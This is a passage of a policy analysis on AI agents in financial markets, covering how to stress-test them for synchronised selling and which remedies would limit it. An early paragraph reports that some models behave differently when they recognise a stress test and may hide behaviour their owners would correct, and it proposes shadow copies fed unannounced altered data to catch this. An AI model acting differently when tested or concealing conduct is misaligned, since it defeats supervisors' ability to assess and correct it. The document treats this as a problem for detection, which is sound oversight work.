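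Some agents are outside the supervisor's reach, including those of foreign hedge funds and private investors. Suppose the tested firms account for 60% of trading and their agents sell £60 million net. Total net sales are £100 million if everyone else acts in the same way, £60 million if the others do nothing, and £20 million if they buy £40 million. The supervisor can narrow this range by building stand-ins for the untested agents from publicly available models, or by sharing scenarios with foreign supervisors. It should publish the remaining range alongside any single estimate.

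A more awkward obstacle is that agents may behave differently when tested. Breeden cited evidence in June that some models do. An agent that recognises a stress test might trade like a careful investor, and a worse one might hide behaviour that its owner would correct. The most promising remedy is to run a copy of each agent alongside the live one for months. The copy reads the same real data but sends its orders to a simulated exchange. On a few unannounced days, the supervisor changes the copy's data. If the copy and the live agent trade alike on ordinary days, the copy probably hasn't treated the whole run as a test, though it could still spot an altered day. Realistic data make that less likely, since a headline with no other coverage and no reaction in related shares is easy to recognise as fake. The false data must never reach the live agent, because real trades based on them would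 harm other investors.

Firms might also tune their agents to known scenarios. To detect this, the supervisor can publish the types of shock but generate new versions for each test, then compare an agent's results on old and new versions. If an agent sells 5% of its holding in last year's scenarios and 60% in new ones of similar severity, the firm has tuned it to the old scenarios. Pass marks for individual firms would give them more reason to do this. Even if pass marks worked, they could do harm, because 50 agents trained to give the same approved answer would be more alike than before.

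Consortium members suggested wargaming possible failures instead of forecasting specific outcomes, which is sensible while so little is known. Even an unrealistic test could reveal a shared supplier or a cluster of loss limits. But a regulator that wants to set limits or require changes based on a test's numbers needs evidence that they are roughly accurate.

### Checking the predictions against real shocks

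The strongest evidence would be predictions that hold up in later market shocks. Before a shock, the supervisor should store the tested agents, the market model and a written forecast of how the group would respond to falls of different sizes. After the shock, it gives the stored agents the day's real prices and news, minute by minute, and compares their orders with the ones the live agents placed. The stored agents must not be able to search the web for what happened next. Past crashes are a poor substitute because a model may have learned about them in training.

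The agents and the market model need separate checks because their errors can cancel out. Suppose the test predicts £200 million of sales and a 0.02% price drop for each £1 million sold, for a total fall of 4%. If the agents actually sell £100 million and each £1 million lowers the price by 0.04%, the price also falls by 4%. The predicted fall is correct, but both estimates behind it are wrong by a factor of two, so the test would fail the next time either number changed.

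A forecast also has to be more accurate than a simple rule, such as assuming that each agent will sell the same fraction as it did after the last fall of that size. If the rule is just as accurate, the supervisor could save a lot of work by using it instead.

Large shocks are too rare to provide this evidence quickly. Even if the test correctly gives a 10% chance that agents will deepen a shock by more than 5 points, ten shocks in a row would pass without that happening 35% of the time. Profit warnings and surprising economic figures are far more common, so a supervisor could use them to learn within a year or so whether the test predicts which agents sell, how quickly, and how closely their orders are related. The supervisor should include the many events after which agents sold together but prices hardly moved, because a test that predicts a crash every time is useless.

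A test that works on small events could still fail in a crisis. The six US banks, for example, had nearly unrelated results until August 1998. It would help to check whether the forecasts get worse as the events get larger. If they are good for 1% falls, poor for 3% falls and useless for 5% falls, the supervisor would know before a 10% fall happens not to trust the forecast for it.

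## Ways to limit synchronised action

If a stress test finds that agents would sell together, the right remedy depends on the cause. Adding a second model supplier doesn't help if every fund has the same loss limit, and staggering those limits doesn't stop agents from selling together when they all believe the same false headline.

| Remedy | Acts mainly on | Who could impose it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
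| Different risk triggers, slower selling | Common triggers | Regulators of funds and advisers | Some clients sell later, at lower prices |
| Trading halts | Any joint selling on an exchange | Exchanges, with the market regulator's approval | Buyers have to stop too |
| Order limits and kill switches | One firm's faulty agent | Market regulators, exchanges and brokers | They can block sound trades |
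| Different models or data | Common views | Regulators, probably with new powers | Some firms use worse models |
| Stability in agents' objectives | Common views and triggers | Regulators, for all firms at once | It conflicts with duties to clients |
| Capital and cash buffers | Common positions and triggers | Bank, fund and pension regulators | Idle money earns less |
| Supplier oversight | Errors that one supplier spreads | Finance ministries and regulators | Slower updates |

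### A simulation of AI wealth managers

The fullest comparison of remedies so far is *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), which simulates 3,000 agents that manage ordinary people's savings by trading 20 large US stocks. Each agent forms a view of the stocks, adjusts its client's portfolio, runs a risk check and trades. Half the agents cut their holdings when volatility rises above a target, and three in ten halve their holdings after a 15% loss. In the main runs, the agents together hold 5% of the market, and their trades move prices.

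The agents follow fixed rules, but Kohli set the correlation between their views from measurements of real models. The average correlation between two agents' views is

$$r=(1-h)\,[\,c+(1-c)H\,]$$

Here $h$ is the part of a view that comes from the client's own circumstances, which Kohli set at 0.4. The correlation between different models, $c$, is 0.48, from Ross and colleagues. $H$ is the chance that two random clients use the same provider. One provider had about 80% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which puts $H$ at 0.66. The formula gives a correlation of 0.49, so the agents are equivalent to about 2.0 independent investors, however many clients they serve. Even if no two clients shared a provider, the equivalent number would rise only to 3.5.

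Having more providers does not necessarily make such a market safer. Kohli measured the tail loss, which is the market-wide fall caused by the agents' own trading that is exceeded in only 1% of five-day periods. It grew from 0.62% when agents held 1% of the market to 2.16% when they held 15%, but it did not rise with provider concentration. When agents held strong views, the tail loss was 2.05% if those views were independent and 1.44% if a single provider served everyone.

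The main reason is that the agents mostly act on their views by moving money between stocks. An agent that likes one company buys its shares and sells shares in others, which hardly changes its total holding. The whole market falls when agents cut all their holdings at once, which the risk triggers make them do in this simulation.

A second reason depends on assuming that price impact grows with the square root of net orders. Suppose agents have bought 4 units of one stock and sold 4 of another, moving the prices by +2% and −2%. If a risk trigger then makes them sell 1 unit of each, net orders become +3 and −5, the price effects become +1.73% and −2.24%, and the average price falls by only 0.25%. Without the earlier trades, the same sales would have lowered both prices by 1%. When Kohli made impact proportional to net orders instead, concentration had no clear effect in either direction.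 The evidence that concentration did not raise tail losses is therefore stronger than the evidence that it lowered them.

Kohli then tested remedies by rerunning the same markets with one change at a time:

| Change | Tail loss | Clients' risk-adjusted return, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% | +0.03 |
| Much more personalised views | +6% | +0.41 |
| Heavy random noise in each agent's views | +12% | −2.26 |
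| Orders spread over five days | −24% | +0.40 |
| Varied risk triggers | −52% | −0.02 |
| Limit on agents' share of trading | −35% | 0.00 |
| Spread orders, varied triggers and the limit together | −63% | +0.36 |

When agents' net trading passes 20% of a normal day's volume, the limit caps it at 10%. Used alone, the limit took effect on about 15% of days, but this fell to 0.7% when orders were also spread and triggers varied. A tighter limit used alone cut the tail loss by 59% but restricted trading on more than half of all days.

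The reduction from the three measures together stayed between 59% and 70% under 14 other sets of assumptions. But the gain to clients ranged from −1.03 to +2.73 points in those runs, and no estimate was distinguishable from zero.

The most effective measure depended on the trigger. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the targets and related settings cut the tail loss by 65%, and spreading orders over five days cut it by 19%. When every agent had a loss limit, spreading orders cut the tail loss by 34%, while varying the limits made no clear difference. Kohli's explanation is that slower selling can't prevent a rise in volatility that comes from real news, but it does reduce the further losses that a large sale causes. In effect, the loss limits also varied already, because clients held different amounts of shares. Varying the limits did help in the example of the ten bond funds,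 which had identical holdings.

Both measures have drawbacks that the simulation leaves out. A fund that must meet a margin call tomorrow can't spread its sales over a week. If firms choose their own triggers, each has a reason to pick a tight one and sell before the others, which would bunch the triggers again. A regulator could prevent this by assigning triggers at random within a safe range, but it would have to explain to some savers why their protection started later than other people's.

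### Where model concentration still matters

In the simulation, when agents held stronger views, the extreme five-day moves they caused in individual stocks grew from 3.9% to 4.85%, while the tail loss for the whole market barely changed. This fits with Wang and Saxena's simulation, in which one false headline crashed one company's shares. Kohli recommends model diversity and personalisation to limit this kind of crowding. Personalised views reduced the moves of stocks relative to the market by 10% to 15%. Adding providers reduced them by about 5% when agents held stronger views and by 1%, which is within the margin of error, when they held weaker views.

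Concentration among providers matters more when an error affects only one of them. Kohli fed agents falsely pessimistic views for five days. The market fell 1.05% when the error affected only the provider that served 80% of agents, and 0.19% when it affected only one of ten equal providers. When every provider passed on the false views, as might happen if they all read the same poisoned source, the market fell between 1.2% and 1.3%, whether there were ten equal providers or one dominant one. The three trading measures roughly halved that fall.

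This test also exposes the simulation's main weakness. In ordinary runs the agents disagree about which stocks to prefer, so shared views rarely make them sell everything. Other shared views, such as a fear of war or a banking crisis, could make every agent do so. Kohli's conclusion that regulators should target automation instead of models therefore holds only for the kinds of views in the simulation.

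Kohli also chose the share of agents with risk triggers, and represented all other investors by a formula in which buyers never run out of money. When he made buyers retreat more sharply in a crisis, one of three simulated markets collapsed, though all three survived with the combined measures. The simulation has no bonds. Its tail loss was 1.41% in one experiment and 1.95% in another, under what appear to be the same settings. A regulator could reasonably conclude that varied triggers deserve a trial, but not that they would cut real losses by 63%.

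### Measuring joint selling without seeing each firm's trades

A limit on agents' combined trading requires someone to know the total. Kohli proposes a fragility index that needs only this total and public prices:

$$\text{index}=\frac{Y\sigma\sqrt{q}}{1-f}$$

Here $Y$ measures price impact, $\sigma$ is the market's daily volatility, and $q$ is how much the agents' net orders vary from day to day, as a share of normal volume. As before, the feedback fraction $f$ is the further fall that agents cause after a 1% fall. With $Y=1$, volatility of 1.2%, $q$ of 4% and $f$ of 0.1, the index is 0.27%. If $q$ quadruples, the index doubles.

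Kohli calculated the index from the first half of each of 240 simulated markets and used it to predict the tail loss in the second half. The index explained 56% of the variation between markets, compared with 23% for the agents' market share and none for provider concentration. The typical error was still 0.39 percentage points, against a median tail loss of 0.87%. Kohli calculated and tested the index on data from the same simulator, so the result is little evidence of how accurate it would be in a real market.

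Firms could use *secure aggregation* to supply the total without revealing their own trades. Suppose A sells £5 million, B sells £2 million and C buys £1 million. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one firm adds to its figure and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 30 for A and B, 12 for A and C, and 7 for B and C, the firms report 47, −21 and −20. The random numbers hide each firm's trades but cancel out when the reports are added, leaving the true total of £6 million in net sales. Adding a little random noise to the total also prevents anyone from working out what a single client did, a protection known as *differential privacy*.

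The same method can measure how alike agents are. If 100 agents each scale their orders to a variance of 1, the variance of the sum is 100 when they act independently and 10,000 when they act identically. A variance of 5,000 implies an effective number of 2, meaning that the sum varies as much as it would with two independent groups of 50 identical agents.

The privacy noise hardly mattered for large groups. With 10 million clients, a trading limit based on the noisy total worked as well as one based on the exact figure. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise made the limit take effect on an extra 23% of days. The method relies on firms reporting honestly. It also can't identify who is selling or why, so a supervisor would still need the inventory and tests of individual agents.

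### Halting the whole market

Once a sell-off has started, an exchange can stop it without knowing the cause. US exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. These rules date from after the 1987 crash. The exchanges write them and the SEC approves them.

The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. Every stock in the index resumed trading within 15 minutes of each halt ending, and quoted prices soon became steadier. On all four days the index later fell below the level at which trading had stopped, but its loss never reached 13%. The group consisted of the exchanges and FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulator,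 with advice from trading firms, so it was largely reviewing its own members' rules. It also had no comparable days without halts, and central banks were supporting markets at the time.

China's experience was much worse. Its regulator introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if the index fell 5% and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) report in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that on 4 January 2016, the first day of trading under the rule, the index fell 5%, and the fall reached 7% seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January both halts happened again, the whole session lasted half an hour, and the regulator suspended the rule that day. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment.

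A likely reason for the difference is what investors expected to happen next:

| | First halt | Next halt | Time from reopening to next halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, October 1997 | 4.5% fall | About 7%, closed for the day | 24 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% fall | 7%, closed for the day | 7 minutes |
| US, March 2020 | 7% fall | 13%, for 15 minutes | Never reached |

In 1997 and 2016, the second threshold was close, and investors who waited risked being unable to sell until the next day. In March 2020, the next threshold was further away, and investors expected only a short interruption to trading.

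### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

The *magnet effect* is the idea that an approaching trading halt draws prices towards it. Chen and colleagues showed how it can arise even when nobody panics. Suppose optimists think a share is worth $100 and pessimists think it is worth $90. If optimists own 80% of the wealth, the price is about $98. Some optimists have borrowed to buy and won't be able to sell if the market closes, so they reduce their borrowing as the threshold gets nearer. At the threshold, the price has to fall to the pessimists' $90. The drop is largest when there are few pessimists, because the price was then furthest above their valuation. In the model, the market stays closed until the end of the day, so the model fits China's 7% rule better than a 15-minute pause.

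Evidence from actual halts is mixed. In the published version of the paper, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) report that data support their predictions of higher volatility and a burst of trading near a halt. In China, *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that individual shares were pulled more strongly towards their own daily price ceilings as a market-wide halt drew nearer, though only a few shares hit those ceilings. But the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the March 2020 halts.

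The MWCB Working Group also rejected a magnet effect at 7% and 13%, partly because prices kept falling after the 7% halt. That is weak evidence, since a magnet effect concerns selling before the halt. On three of the four days, the halt came within six minutes of the opening, which left little earlier trading to observe. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, where investors have the most reason to rush to sell because trading stops for the day.

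AI agents can read the exchange's rules, so they might learn to sell ahead of a trading halt. A stress test could check this by running the same shock with and without the halt and comparing how much the agents sell when prices are just above the level that triggers it.

### Pausing single shares

The *limit up-limit down* rule, which Wang and Saxena included in their simulation, blocks trades in a stock at prices too far from its recent average. If the price stays at the limit, the exchange pauses trading for five minutes and restarts it with an auction. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, compared this rule with the simpler pauses it replaced in 2013. Under the new rule, pauses became less frequent for large stocks but more frequent for small ones. The number of cancelled trades, a rough measure of trades at plainly wrong prices, did not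 fall. Prices tended to return to their earlier range after a pause, so many pauses seem to have dealt with a brief shortage of buyers or sellers.

The rule's most severe test came on 24 August 2015. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) reported 1,278 pauses that day, 1,058 of them in just 327 exchange-traded products. These are mostly funds that hold many shares but trade like a single share. When the New York Stock Exchange opened, nearly half of the shares they held had not started trading, so dealers struggled to judge what the funds were worth. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the pauses resulted from both a spike in trading and a withdrawal of dealers' orders.

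Nadig (2015) reports in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* that 60% of the trading pauses on 24 August 2015 came while prices were rising from their lows, so a rule meant to stop a collapse mostly interrupted the recovery. Stopping all traders when the market is short of buyers carries this danger.

The *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, by the exchanges and FINRA, found no need to change the price limits based on evidence from 2025. The SEC has since approved limits for overnight trading, which matter more if agents trade around the clock. But exchange rules don't cover most corporate bonds, which investors trade through dealers, so a halt of this kind would not have helped the ten bond funds.

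### Order limits, kill switches and stop-losses

Firms also have to control their own software. In the US, the SEC's Market Access Rule makes brokers check orders before they reach an exchange and block any that are too large, oddly priced or beyond a customer's credit limit. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* lists these checks among the improvements in market safety since 2005. FINRA also gives brokers guidance on testing and supervising trading algorithms.

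European Union rules are more detailed. A firm must test an algorithm before using it, cap the price, value and number of its orders, and review its systems every year. It must also show that those systems can handle twice the peak message traffic of the past six months, and have a *kill switch* that lets it cancel all its outstanding orders at once. The UK kept much the same rules after leaving the EU.

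These controls work well against a single malfunctioning program, but they do much less when many programs, each working as intended, sell at the same time. If ten bond funds each have an order limit of £25 million and each sells £20 million, every order passes and the market receives £200 million of sell orders. The EU test covers whether an algorithm would contribute to disorderly trading, but a firm can't assess that properly without knowing what other firms' algorithms would do.

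A kill switch leaves the firm's holdings in place, while a stop-loss sells them, which can push prices past other firms' limits, as in Wang and Saxena's simulation. The danger also appeared in real trading in August 2015. A financial adviser told InvestmentNews that his orders to sell after a 15% loss went through at losses of about 30%, and prices had mostly recovered by midday.

Halting an agent has its own risks. The firm still owns the assets and may have to hedge them or meet a margin call, so someone has to be able to take over. If many firms use their kill switches at once, the market also loses their buy orders, as it did in May 2010.

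Breeden raised the possibility of a market-wide mechanism that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. To halt only AI agents, exchanges would need to know which orders came from them, and current records can't reliably identify a shared model. Regulators might do better to let agents reduce risk slowly, or only buy, than to freeze them completely. Nobody has tested those options against a full halt.

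### Requiring different models

A diversity rule would act directly on common views, but it needs a definition of diversity. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) defines a measure of heterogeneity that covers models, data, prompts and objectives. It treats dependence on the same suppliers, and reacting to the same signals at the same speed, as separate risks, though regulators could confuse them with a lack of heterogeneity.

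A cap on each supplier's market share would be easy to enforce but might achieve little. It would limit the damage from one compromised provider, as in Kohli's test. It would do less to reduce the correlation between different companies' models, which Ross and colleagues found to be higher for more capable models. A better rule would limit how closely agents' actions may agree in a stress test and let firms choose how to meet that limit.

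The best evidence for a diversity rule is the simulation of insurers, in which more risk models meant fewer defaults. However, such a rule would make some funds use less accurate models. If the best model misjudges 5% of companies and the fourth best misjudges 9%, requiring a fund to use the fourth leaves its clients worse off on most days in return for protection in a rare crisis. Bank regulators have also spent years narrowing the differences between VaR models, so a diversity rule would require them to reverse part of that policy. Regulators could begin with the less burdensome option of not recommending one standard model, data set or prompt.

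### Putting market stability into an agent's objective

Breeden also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy aims. When one of the ten bond funds sells £20 million, the price falls 0.4%. The seller loses about £0.3 million on the £80 million of bonds it keeps, while the other nine funds together lose £3.6 million. An agent whose objective counted both losses would sell less, or more slowly.

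Developers could probably make language-model agents behave this way, since Lopez-Lira's agents followed their instructions even when this lost them money. Giving firms an incentive to adopt the instruction is harder, because a fund manager has a duty to its own clients, and a fund that holds back while the others sell suffers the whole fall in prices. A firm would have good reason to weaken the instruction unless every competitor had to follow it too. Regulators would therefore have to impose the same objective on all firms, and check compliance by testing the agents' behaviour instead of reading their prompts.

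The objective might also stop prices from adjusting when they should. If bonds really are worth 10% less, agents that avoid moving the price will keep it too high, and people who buy in the meantime will overpay. If agents all wait for the market to calm down, they may all start selling when it does. A charge for selling quickly into a thin market would give firms a similar incentive and would be easier to monitor.

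### Buffers against forced selling

Capital and cash buffers raise the loss that a firm can take before it has to sell, without changing the agents' reasoning. The firms in the earlier example hold £100 million of bonds and must keep their assets below 20 times their equity. With £7 million of equity, a firm has to sell once the bonds fall more than 2.1%. With £8 million, the threshold is 3.2%. The extra equity therefore helps limit synchronised selling that comes from common positions as well as common triggers, whatever caused the fall.

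In the Bank of England's hypothetical exercise, larger buffers protected LDI funds and the gilt market, which directly supports using them. Corporate bond sales followed, and regulators could reduce such sales by giving funds months to rebuild their buffers.

A regulator could add a surcharge for firms whose agents act like other firms' agents. Beale, Rand and colleagues suggested rewarding banks for diversifying differently from one another, and the surcharge would apply that idea to behaviour as well as holdings. It would have to stay fixed during a crisis. If it rose whenever agents became more correlated, firms would need more capital just as prices were falling, which would cause the sales the surcharge was meant to prevent. Bank regulators can already set capital requirements, and clearing houses set margin under supervision. Hedge funds and family offices are harder to reach, except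 through the banks that lend to them.

### Overseeing the suppliers

If one company's faulty update can mislead hundreds of agents, it makes sense to supervise that company directly. In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a *critical third party*, which makes its services to the financial sector subject to Bank of England and FCA rules. The EU has a similar system under its Digital Operational Resilience Act. Both regimes mainly address outages and cyberattacks, but the UK rules also cover how suppliers manage changes to their services.

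The most useful requirement would be for suppliers to release updates in stages. If a supplier gives a new model to a tenth of its financial customers first, a hidden error affects only that tenth while supervisors compare their agents' decisions with everyone else's. Customers could also keep the old version running as a fallback. Delaying updates conflicts with Breeden's warning that firms must quickly install fixes for newly found software flaws. Suppliers could therefore send security fixes to everyone at once and release changes in the model's judgement gradually.

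Oversight of this kind would not make different suppliers' models less alike. It would also require cooperation between countries, since much of the world rents models from a few US and Chinese companies. If firms download an open model and run it themselves, the supervisor has no supplier to contact.

### Keeping credit available

For banks, the main tool against a joint cut in lending is a capital buffer that regulators release in a downturn. Suppose a bank has £100 million of capital and must hold capital equal to 8% of its loans plus a 2% buffer, so it can lend £1 billion. A recession raises the 8% requirement to 8.5%. With the buffer still in place, the bank has to cut its loans to £952 million. If the regulator releases the buffer, the same capital supports £1.18 billion of loans. The UK's Financial Policy Committee, which makes this decision, released the buffer in March 2020.

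Releasing a capital buffer counters a trigger that banks share, the rising capital charge that made German banks cut lending in 2008. It does little when the agents share a judgement about borrowers. If every lending agent rates restaurants as too risky, spare capital won't get a restaurant a loan. A release can fail even when the agents assess risk correctly, if the bank's managers relax their targets but nobody changes the approval cut-off in the software. Regulators should ask banks how they would adjust the agent after a release. Lenders that aren't banks usually have no such buffer.

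A lender could rely less on a shared view by having an independent second model, built on different data, review the applicants its main model refuses. Nobody appears to have tested this across a whole lending market. For the lender to profit, the second model would have to be very good at finding the few applicants whom the first one misjudged. Suppose a loan earns £500 if the borrower repays and loses £8,000 if she defaults. If the second model picks 50 refused applicants and two of them default, the lender gains £8,000. If four default, it loses £9,000.

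A lender can use a second, independent model more safely by sending cases where the two models disagree to a loan officer. It can also use the second model as an alarm. If the main model cuts approvals by 10 percentage points in a month and the independent one would have cut them by 3, the lender should find out why before it refuses thousands of people. Bank supervisors could require this under their existing rules on checking models, but they would have to make sure that lenders didn't all buy the same second model.
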